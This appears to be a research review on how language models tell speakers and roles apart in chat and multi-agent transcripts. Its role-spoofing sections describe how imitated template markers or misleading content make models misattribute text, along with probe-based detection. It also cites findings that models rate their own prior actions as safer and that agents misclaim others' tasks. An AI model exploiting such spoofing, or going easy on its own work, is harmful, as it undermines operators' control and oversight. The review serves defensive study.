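Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models identify the speaker only partly from style. They distinguish content cues, which come from the style and meaning of a message, from structural cues, which come from the tokens around it. As content cues, a short request suggests a user and a block of structured data suggests a tool, regardless of how the message is tagged. A word like "user" where a message appears to start is a structural cue.

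To compare the two, they gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They checked whether the model gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability. This "who said what" test measures attribution separately from an agent's other tasks, such as deciding whether to follow an instruction.

The test used two kinds of misleading conversation. In one, the researchers merged several consecutive messages into a single message, so some of the text sat under the wrong role with nothing around it to suggest a new message. This would mislead a model that relied on content. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, which removed any link between content and role, and included ordinary text that resembled the template's markers, which would mislead a model that trusted anything resembling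 a marker.

Models differed in which cue misled them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but it failed when the structure was. Content misled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often than structure did. This seems inconsistent with the idea that style alone determines the perceived role, at least for these models.

I would not read the results as measuring the exact mix of cues in each model, though.

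For the structural test, Edelman and colleagues tried several imitations of the markers on each model and reported the most effective one, but they made no such selection for the content test. The results also changed with the wording of the question. Still, they establish that models use both kinds of cue and that the balance varies from model to model.

### Why training need not produce the right rule

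Working out a message's role should be easy, because ordinary text can imitate the template's reserved start token but cannot contain it. A model only has to find the last real start token before a passage and read the role name after it.

Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each can do this. In the first layer, each role word picks up information about whether a start token comes just before it. In the second, the head looks for the most recent role word with that information and reads off the role. The same network can also judge by content. For each word x, it stores how much more common the word is in user messages than in tool messages:

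ℓ(x) = log(probability of x in user messages / probability of x in tool messages)

Averaging ℓ over nearby words gives a content score C, which is positive for text that sounds like a user. Let r be +1 if the role word says "user" and −1 if it says "tool". In simplified form, the network's verdict is

z = (1 − w)C + wr

where w is the weight on structure. A positive z means "user" and a negative z means "tool". Another setting, η, determines how far ordinary text that resembles a start token counts as one. It runs from 0, where only real start tokens count, to 1, where imitations count equally. The table shows what happens under three rules, assuming the content is distinctive enough for the first to work.

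| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Misleading structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content (w = 0) | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Trust anything like a start token (w = 1, η = 1) | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Trust only real start tokens (w = 1, η = 0) | right | right | right | right |

All three rules work in normal conversations, so training on normal conversations gives a model little reason to prefer the correct one. For the two structural rules, it gives no reason at all if the training data contain no imitation start tokens, because changing η then has no effect on the network's activations or verdicts, and training cannot favour one value over another. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already asked whether such training teaches models to distinguish roles or just to memorise known triggers.

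Edelman and colleagues then trained small two-layer models to see which rule they would learn. In this toy setting, user and tool messages drew their words from different distributions, and the model had to reply differently to each. Training had three stages:

1. The model first learned from text in which 90% of conversations had no separators at all. The rest had separators made of ordinary tokens.
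2. It then learned from conversations with reserved start and end tokens, as chat models do.
3. Finally, half of the conversations included messages with the other role's typical words, and the model learned to reply according to the true role.

After the second stage, the models handled normal conversations almost perfectly and ignored misleading structure, but misleading content caused errors. Their attention went almost entirely to nearby content words. After the third stage, they handled misleading content, and their attention had moved to the latest role word at the apparent start of a message. But they did not distinguish real start tokens from imitations, so misleading structure now led them to assign the wrong role.

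A similar experiment on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave much the same result. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on conversations with misleading content and another on conversations with misleading structure. They tested both on the "who said what" question, using new examples and a new wording. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test conversations | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on misleading structure |
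|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means the original model consistently followed the misleading cue. Each copy learned not to follow the cue it was trained on, but improved very little on the other. The toy model is therefore a plausible guide to larger models, although neither experiment shows that a model trained on both cues would fail. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training may remove these particular errors.

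### Detecting a wrongly perceived role

The software that runs a model always records the true role of each message. If a probe can read the role that the model assigns internally, a mismatch between the two reveals role confusion. Edelman and colleagues built such a detector for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Like the probes of Ye and colleagues, their probes never learn from the style of a role. Edelman and colleagues went further by filling the training conversations with random tokens, which have no style or meaning. They also used conversations of many messages instead of single messages, and read all the model's layers at once.

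The new probes detected more than 99% of the misleading messages that had changed the model's behaviour at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on over 2,000 normal conversations. Probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues did significantly worse, even after the researchers had picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages from the earlier probes with caution. The new results also strengthen Ye and colleagues' central finding, because some test messages misled by content alone, and probes trained on meaningless text still detected the role that the model had wrongly assigned.

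At first, asking the model who had sent a passage worked as well as the probes. Both models named the wrong source for all the misleading passages and none of the normal ones. But text in the conversation could influence these answers. When it did, Gemma named the wrong source for almost none of the misleading passages and Qwen for 25%, while the probes still flagged all of them. An agent's answer about who said something can therefore differ from the source its activations indicate.

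### Position, role and label

Two other studies from 2026 looked at which of several conflicting instructions a model follows. This is indirect evidence about attribution, since a model can identify a speaker correctly and still ignore their instruction. But the studies hold the text fixed and change only how it reaches the model, so style cannot explain differences in what the model does.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models mutually exclusive instructions, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field name. They recorded which instruction each reply followed and excluded replies that followed none. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, replies followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, replies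 followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

The way a harness formats a shared transcript may therefore affect which request a model favours. Suppose Ben asks for a delay until test 7 passes and Cal asks for a delay to Monday. If the harness joins both requests into one message, Ada's model may favour Ben's because it comes first. If the harness sends them as separate messages, the model may favour Cal's, even though the speakers, labels and words are the same. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used one-line instructions about software tasks and did not include several agents.

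Laddha and colleagues also compared a real system tag with a text label in a user message. In the gpt-oss models, the real tag made an opening instruction 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to win in formatting tasks, but 11 to 14 points less likely to win when the task was to call a tool or write a file. In the Qwen models, the real tag made the instruction less likely to win overall. The reason isn't clear, partly because the system message also contains the tool descriptions. Still, the gpt-oss results show that tags can matter a good deal when the wording stays the same, even in a model whose role scores depend mostly on style.

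Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found similar variation. They measured how much a system tag adds to an instruction's authority:

effect of the system tag = share of replies that follow the system instruction when it conflicts with the user's − the same share when both instructions are in the user message

The effect was positive in three of the eight models, reaching +0.45 in Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 in gpt-oss-20b. It was close to zero in two, one of which has no separate system role in its template. It was negative in the other three, with the lowest value (−0.29) in Llama-3.1-8B.

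Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, but a probe on its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the phrasing. The probe predicts the outcome of the conflict, so it can't show whether the model correctly represented the source of each instruction. Still, the result is a reason not to infer role confusion from behaviour alone. If Ada follows Cal's request over the person's, Ada's model may have correctly represented the request as Cal's.

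Differences between texts may also help a model tell sources apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was just 3 percentage points, and two languages differ much more than two agents' styles do.

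### Agents that sound alike

None of these experiments asked a model to distinguish several agents in a shared transcript, so what follows is inference. In the simplest case, teammates Ada, Ben and Cal all run on the same model. Ben's report then reaches Ada's model under a user tag but in the style of Ada's own replies. In the closest experiment, Ye and colleagues put a model's own replies under the wrong tag. The assistant score stayed at 92% under a user tag in the tomato chat, and between 85% and 98% under a tool tag across the four models. Ada's model might therefore represent Ben's words as assistant text despite their tag.

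That would be role confusion, but Ada wouldn't necessarily claim Ben's work as a result. Text can sound like an assistant without sounding like Ada's own, and the model may have a self-index that marks its own messages separately. The name "Ben:" at the start of the message could also help, because plain statements about the source strongly affected the user score. The experiments with assistant-style text didn't include name labels.

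Style helps even less in telling Ben from Cal when both are copies of one model. Giving them different personas may not change this much. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined four characters played by a Gemma model and found that they kept a substantial part of the internal features associated with the ordinary assistant, but differed in tone and in the concepts they brought up. Ben and Cal would therefore still differ somewhat in style, but perhaps not enough to identify which of them wrote a short message.

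The subject of a message is another clue to who wrote it. Ben runs the tests, so a model could guess that a sentence about test 7 is his. But if Cal hears about the failure from a customer and writes "Test 7 fails again", the same guess would credit the report to Ben. These errors would be hard to notice in a team with well-separated jobs, because guessing from the subject would usually be right.

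If the harness gives each agent's message its own tag and puts the label first, the model could identify the speaker by going back to the latest real start token and reading the role and then the name. It could then ignore a "Ben:" in the middle of Cal's message. If the harness joins the whole transcript into one message, the model has only labels and content to go on. Even with separate messages, the work on training suggests that a model won't necessarily learn to rely on the start token, because trusting every "Ben:" works just as well in most transcripts.

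### Agents that sound different

When a team's agents run on different models, their styles can be recognisable. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had four commercial models analyse political statements under the same instructions and removed identifying information from the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the four, and Llama-3.3-70B, which was not, then had to name the model family behind each text. Claude was right 70.4% of the time without examples, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled examples. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 38.7% with them.

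In a shared transcript, earlier labelled messages could serve as the examples. After reading several messages marked "Ben:", Ada's model might recognise an unlabelled one as Ben's. It might also credit a message to Ben because it sounds like him, even if the message is labelled "Cal:". Dietrich's task doesn't show that models do either of these things unprompted, because they were told to name the author of one text at a time from a short list.

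Older models did much worse at this. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models from five families to identify which family had written answers to maths, coding, writing and opinion questions. The models were best at identifying their own family and struggled with most others, though GPT models were somewhat easier to recognise. Many identified their own family's texts more than 90% of the time, but this may partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. On maths problems, the GPT family scored only 0.37 for recognising itself on the F1 measure, which also penalises wrongly claiming other families' texts. Familiarity with a style probably matters too, since accuracy was 33.8% on text from models released before the identifying model's training data ended and 14.9% on text from later ones.

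The distinction between different models and copies of one model also appears in work with trained classifiers. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified the model behind an agent with 98% accuracy from a few turns of conversation. Deciding whether two conversations came from the same agent was harder. For agents whose instructions the classifier had not seen before, the AUC was 0.77 with a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. Ada's model has no special training for the task and can learn only from the messages in its own transcript.

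## The view that models mainly separate their own words from everyone else's

Chat training usually teaches a model to write only the assistant's messages, so the model may treat those messages differently from everything else it reads. On this view, the main division in Ada's input is between Ada's own messages, which have the assistant tag, and all the others. A signal marking this division could stop Ada from claiming Ben's test report as its own, but it would not show whether the report came from Ben or Cal. About half of the open models tested so far have such a signal, although it sometimes depends on small details of the chat template. Other experiments suggest a different division, between the current speaker and earlier speakers.

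### A mark on the model's own messages

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how models represent the same text in different roles. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions, each about 50 to 65 tokens long, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. They put each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and kept the text and the question after it the same across roles. The model had not written any of these texts, so only the assistant tag made a message "its own". A harness also uses the assistant tag to present Ada's earlier messages to Ada's model.

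They describe the activations at each token as a sum:

h ≈ c + 1[r = A] u + ε

Here h is the list of activations, c is the part due to the content and the ongoing computation, and r is the role of the message. The term 1[r = A] equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 for any other. The self-index is u, a difference that marks the message as the model's own, and ε is everything else. If u is the main effect of the role, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together and the assistant version should lie apart. Li and colleagues measured this with a ratio of distances:

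R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from both, R_A is 0.25. They calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. They counted a layer as carrying the self-index if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80% of 75 test texts, and they counted a model as carrying it if at least one layer beyond the first third did.

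Of 25 open models, 13 met this criterion. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was distinct from the others in every layer and every test text. From the first third of a message to the last, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half. This is encouraging for longer messages, but an agent's report can be many times longer than these texts.

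Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message: "you (the AI assistant)", the user or the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds. Seven models did, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

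C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. The table shows how often each of the seven answered "you" when it could reason first. MiMo is an exception, because it answered without written reasoning even in this mode.

| Model | "You" for its own messages | "You" for user or system messages, whichever was higher |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
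| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

The threshold is lenient. EXAONE passed although it failed to claim most of its own messages, while GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has the self-index in all 40 layers, narrowly missed with 9% against 0%. The relevant result holds wherever the line falls among these models. No model without a clear internal mark recognised its own messages, although some models with one hardly use it when asked who wrote something.

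This result is compatible with the role-probe finding that style outweighs the tag in gpt-oss-20b, because neutral descriptions have no distinctive style and the tag is the only clue to their source. Neither experiment measured the self-index on text that sounds like the model's own but has a user tag. Ben's report reaches Ada in this form if both run on the same model.

### Removing and adding the mark

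To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it. In each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differs most from the user version. They then replaced a message's values along these directions with those from the same text in the other role:

x_new = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the list of activations at a token of the message, y is the list at the same token when the text has the other role, and B contains the eight directions. Everything outside those directions stays the same. To remove the mark, the researchers gave an assistant message the values that the same text has along those directions as a user message. To add it, they did the reverse.

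They edited six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. When they removed the mark, every model answered "you" for at most 7% of its own messages. Adding the mark to a user message made every model claim the message as its own more often. This closed 60% of the gap between user and assistant messages in gpt-oss-20b, but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Changing eight random directions had much less effect in most models. The edited models could still repeat the last number in the message and multiply two numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits didn't simply confuse them.

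In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the template tokens that close the message. If a harness joins several agents' messages into one block, the template closes only the whole block, so Ada's earlier proposal would have no closing tokens of its own from which the model could later read the mark.

Agents rarely need to say who wrote a message, but they often need to act on that information. Li and colleagues tested this without asking the model who wrote anything, using a number-guessing game between the model and the user. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter. If that message has an assistant tag, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it has a user tag, the model should guess a number.

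Two of the six models tended to act as the setter regardless of who had made the announcement, so they were excluded. The other four played correctly in trial games. The table shows how many percentage points the edits added to or subtracted from the share of games in which each model acted as the setter. The second version of the instructions added one sentence telling the model to answer any question that was not a move in the game.

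| Model | Instructions | Mark removed from the model's own announcement | Mark added to the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | first | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | second | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | first | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | first | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | second | −100 | +20 |
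| GLM-5.3-Flash | first | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | second | 0 | +66 |

No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, so the mark does affect what models do, but several effects are zero. When run without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped saying it had written its own messages once the mark was gone. It still acted as the setter in every game, so it must have had some other way to work out its role.

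The game resembles a common situation in a team. If the transcript contains "I will rerun the tests", Ada's model has to identify whether Ada or Ben made the promise. If it wrongly puts its own mark on Ben's message, it might take over Ben's job, which would be misclaiming. Agents also misclaimed assignments in *Mine or Yours?* (2026), where a direct link gave one agent access to another's internal memory.

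### How much depends on the template

Many chat templates add more than a role name to assistant messages. The template of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier reply. When Li and colleagues left out this block and the model answered without reasoning, only 9 of its 64 layers carried the self-index, all in the first fifth. The probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 79% to 10%. By the study's criterion, the model no longer had a self-index. When it reasoned first, it kept the index in most layers and attributed 63% of its messages to itself. Hiding the extra tokens in gpt-oss-20b lowered the share of its messages that it attributed to itself from 77% to 61%.

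Li and colleagues argue that the formatting does not explain the self-index. Two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have a self-index without any such formatting, and adding the mark to a plain user message leads models to claim that message as their own. These are fair points, but the formatting may still matter a great deal. The other 11 models with a self-index all have templates that add something to assistant messages, while at least seven of the 12 models without a self-index have templates that add nothing.

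Comparing Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B can't show whether the self-index comes from training or formatting. The two models have the same architecture, but only Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, so Li and colleagues suggest that it develops in training, perhaps when models learn to act as agents. But Qwen3.6-27B's template also lacks the empty reasoning block, which could explain the difference. For someone building a team of agents, this means one template setting could weaken the signal that identifies Ada's messages to her model.

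A harness that presents the whole discussion as a script may change how a model treats the agent it plays, as well as changing the mark. The Gemma model in *Many Are My Names* kept features of the ordinary assistant when it played a character, but these features were absent from the middle and later layers when it wrote characters in a story. If Ada's model has to continue a script in which Ada is one of several names, it may treat Ada more like a character it is writing about, though the experiment didn't include such scripts.

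### Recognising text without a tag

A model may also react to its own writing when no tag identifies it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this through entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p(v) is the model's probability for v. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 questions. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they had an assistant tag, a user tag or no template. The researchers then repeated the test under the assistant tag with each of the five models as the reader, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

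Training seems to determine whether a model's lower entropy on its own text depends on the tag. G. and Lindsey compared successive versions of OLMo-3-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, OLMo's predictions had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only under the assistant tag. After further training on preferences between replies, the effect also appeared under the user tag and without a template.

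In a team of copies, then, two signals about who wrote Ben's report could conflict. The user tag would mark the message as someone else's, but the text would be as predictable to Ada's model as its own writing. Lower entropy doesn't show that a model would treat the report as its own, and G. and Lindsey point out that they did not test agents, whose inputs mix their own text with tool results and documents.

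When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether someone else had written the opening of its answer, it relied on something other than entropy. If the question was "Think of a food" and the inserted opening was "Haggis is", the model usually reported the insertion. It stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the cached keys and values at the question with those from "Describe haggis". For the five subjects they tested this way, the probability of reporting an inserted opening started between 56% and 99%, then fell to below 1% for four subjects and to 16% for the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete. So the model seems to check whether the text fits the question, and to do so only when it has to judge who wrote the text. If a harness put Ben's report under Ada's assistant tag, Ada's model might be able to detect that the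 report did not fit, but it would not necessarily check.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that these judgements become less reliable when the model plays a character. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged, as each character and as the plain assistant, whether it had written each summary. As the plain assistant, it assigned an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. As a character, it assigned an average probability of 0.78 to having written that character's own summaries, but it sometimes claimed other characters' summaries too. Between the pirate and the dragon, the probability of claiming the other's text was 0.97 in one direction and 0.30 in the other.

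For characters that differ strongly from the assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

advantage = H_assistant(text) − H_character(text)

This is how much more certain the model is about the text when it plays the character than when it is the plain assistant. The formula doesn't include the actual author. A model playing a dragon may find both a pirate's summary and a dragon's summary easier to predict than it would as the assistant, so it could claim both. G. reads this as a test of "me or the usual assistant", although the evidence is correlational. If agents in a team have vivid characters, such a test might distinguish Ada from an ordinary assistant but still confuse Ada with Ben. Speaker labels would help in a real transcript, but the summaries had none.

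A model can also treat its own messages differently without any mistake about who wrote them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and computer actions. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in an earlier assistant message than when it was in a user message. In tests on code, ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99 when the patch was in a user message and 0.92 when it was in an earlier assistant message. Telling the model that it had written something had little effect by itself. The bias was strongest when the text was in an assistant message and the model had actually written it.

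Ada's model might therefore judge the proposal to release on Friday less strictly than if Cal had made it. The result also suggests that "Ada:" written as ordinary text is a weaker cue than the assistant tag. A harness could reduce the bias by putting Ada's work in a user message in a new input and asking the model to review it there.

### Slots for the current and previous character

The self-index belongs to one role, the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey found a more flexible division in the character descriptions discussed earlier, which came in lists of eight and covered 15 traits. They asked whether the activations at the end of a sentence also contain information about the traits of previously described characters.

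An ordinary probe looks for a trait such as patience along a single direction. Their multi-slot probe can use several sets of directions, called slots, and learns which one to read for each character:

α = softmax(Rₑᵀ h)

z_k = W_kᵀ h

p = softmax(Σ α_k z_k)

Here h is the list of activations at a full stop. For character e, Rₑ determines the weight α_k of each slot. W_k turns the activations into slot k's score for each trait, and p combines the scores into probabilities. The softmax function turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

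In Qwen3-32B, the probe's average accuracy for all characters described up to that point rose from 30% with one slot to 47% with two and 56% with four. Guessing would give about 7%. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the one just before. Their directions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model represents "this character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" quite differently. The probe was much less accurate for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

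This suggests that Ada's model may still represent Ben's report while it reads Cal's request. A probe that detects the report in the activations at Cal's message would therefore not show that the model attributes the report to Cal.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested how the model uses the slots, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." To answer who came after Alice, the model used the previous-character slot at Bob's tokens, and patching those tokens shifted the answer. Adding a contrary trait to that slot also made the model more likely to report that two neighbouring characters conflict. But when the model had to name the tall character, or say whether the list included anyone tall, only patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer. Patching Bob's tokens had no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's height there.

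If transcripts work the same way, the answer to "Who reported that test 7 fails?" depends mainly on the activations at Ben's message. The copy at Cal's message might help Ada's model detect that Cal disagrees with Ben, but only if Cal's message comes directly after Ben's.

### When the speaker changes

Bogdan and Lindsey also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The same two slots appeared, along with a third for characters that the current role had described earlier. This third slot held the assistant's characters during an assistant message and the user's during a user message, and neither role had a permanent slot. The results hardly changed when the user and the assistant described themselves instead, and tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct also showed no special treatment of self-descriptions.

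Emotions in dialogue follow a similar pattern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 using dialogues in which they chose the emotions of a human and an AI assistant independently. They looked for each speaker's emotion in the model's activations during that speaker's messages and during the other's. The model represented the present speaker's emotion in much the same way whether the human or the assistant was speaking. It also represented the other speaker's emotion in much the same way for both, in directions nearly at right angles to those for the present speaker. The same two sets of representations appeared when the researchers replaced the speakers' names with those of ordinary characters. So the model represents emotions according to whether they belong to the present speaker or the other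 one, and it can reuse these representations for any two people.

These results differ from the self-index, which stays with the assistant's messages, whereas "present speaker" refers to someone new whenever the turn changes. The findings are compatible because the self-index study examined a mark on whole messages, while the others examined traits and emotions mentioned or expressed in them. The table shows what each would distinguish in Ada's input if it worked the same way there.

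| Message in Ada's input | Self-index | Present speaker | Other speakers so far, besides the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's proposal | yes | Ada | nobody |
| Ben's test report | no | Ben | Ada |
| Cal's request | no | Cal | Ada and Ben |
| Ada's next message | yes | Ada | Ben and Cal |

When Ada's model starts to write, both distinctions group Ben and Cal together, as "not mine" and as "other speakers". The slot for things the current role said earlier doesn't separate them either, because while the model reads Cal's request, the current role is "user", which also covers Ben and the person who set the task.

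### Two statements that share a word

People in a discussion often summarise two positions in one sentence, such as "Ben rejects and Cal accepts the Friday release." The phrase "the Friday release" is the object of both verbs, and a model may have trouble linking it to both Ben and Cal. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences of this form, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They then asked the model what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes.

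Qwen3-32B barely did better than guessing, and many larger models also struggled, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A model could score 75% by storing one of the two links for each object and guessing the other, so scores up to that level don't indicate success. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

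The models had to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing may first split the sentence into two, which removes the problem. Since the most capable models tested could already do the task, newer ones may have no difficulty with it. A team that runs on smaller models would be safer if each agent reported one person's position per sentence.

### Confusing Ben with Cal

A good "mine or not mine" signal can look like full attribution in a two-party chat. If a message isn't the assistant's, it must be the user's. With more agents, the same signal leaves many possible speakers. Suppose n agents write equally many messages, and a model always recognises its own but guesses at random among the other agents for the rest. The share of messages it credits correctly is

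1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (1/(n − 1)) = 2/n

This is 100% for two agents, 67% for three and 33% for six. Such a model would never misclaim a message, so a test that measures only misclaiming would show no errors.

Real models also have speaker labels in the text. Information about these labels can be in c in Li and colleagues' equation, and the markers described earlier could connect each label to a claim. The self-index is compatible with this, but it means that success at recognising one's own messages is poor evidence of success at telling other agents apart.

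None of these experiments involved three or more agents. Li and colleagues compared three roles, but they tested one message at a time and never put two different speakers under the user tag. Bogdan and Lindsey used up to eight characters, but only one or two speakers described them. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between two speakers. With three speakers, the "other speaker" representation might split into separate ones for Ben and Cal, or it might apply only to whoever spoke last.

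### Models without the mark

The best evidence against this view is that 12 of the 25 models had no self-index in the main test, although all of them are released chat models that hold ordinary conversations. They include Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Seed-OSS-36B. A model evidently doesn't need a special mark on its own messages to take its turn. The template's final tag signals when to write, and the content of the messages usually makes clear what to answer.

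A model can lack a self-index and still track roles. Li and colleagues test whether the assistant version of a text stands further apart than the user and system versions do, so a model could represent all three roles clearly and fail because none of them stands out. This is probably true of at least two of the 12. In the work on role spoofing discussed earlier, Edelman and colleagues could read the perceived role of messages very accurately from the activations of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, and neither model has a self-index in the main test. Such models may treat "assistant" as one role among several, which fits the other two views better than this one.

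Whether a model has a self-index also depends on the order of the conversation. In the main test, the message came before any user had spoken. When the message instead answered a user's request, as replies normally do, Gemma-4-31B had a self-index at the point where it begins its next answer, and it recognised its own messages. Li and colleagues tested 17 models in this order, and only four had no self-index. The main test may therefore understate how common the self-index is in normal conversations, although some models still work without one.

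## Whether attribution holds as speakers and turns multiply

Most of the experiments described so far used one or two speakers or a short list of facts. A team of agents can produce dozens of messages, and a method that works for three claims may fail for twenty. In lists of 20 facts, models track the order of the middle items less precisely and depend more on the words themselves. In benchmarks with several human speakers and correct labels, models score between 72% and 94% on questions that depend on who said what. It isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the number of speakers or turns, because the benchmarks also differ in task, model and scoring.

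### Three ways to find an answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* gives models lists of short facts, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "What does Ann love?" Earlier work on lookbacks and ordering IDs had suggested that a model finds the answer by its position in the list. The researchers call this the positional mechanism and propose that two others work alongside it.

- The positional mechanism registers that Ann is in the second pair and returns the food from the second pair.
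- The lexical mechanism uses the word "Ann" and returns the food from whichever pair contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, "pie", and follows it to that word in the text.

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism. Suppose the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The model can't look for a name that has "tea" stored with it, because it processed "Tim" before it reached "tea". But it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to the name.

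In a transcript where each message starts with a speaker label, "Who said that test 7 fails?" is a question of this kind, because the name comes before the claim. "What did Ben say?" asks for the claim that follows a name, so the lexical mechanism could answer it.

### Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so a correct answer can't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of texts for which the mechanisms give different answers after activation patching. This is their example with four facts.

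| Place | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They patched the last token's activations from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the food. The patch should therefore carry whatever the model was using to find Ann's food.

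If the patch carries "second place", the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original. If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patch carried the finished answer rather than a pointer. To check this, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second text to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one, by which point it had retrieved the word. So the earlier patch must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

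### Twenty groups of facts

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from the Gemma 2 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They gave all nine two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it eight more, on subjects such as transport, sport and laboratory experiments. Most tasks linked three items in each group, for example a musician, a style of music and an instrument.

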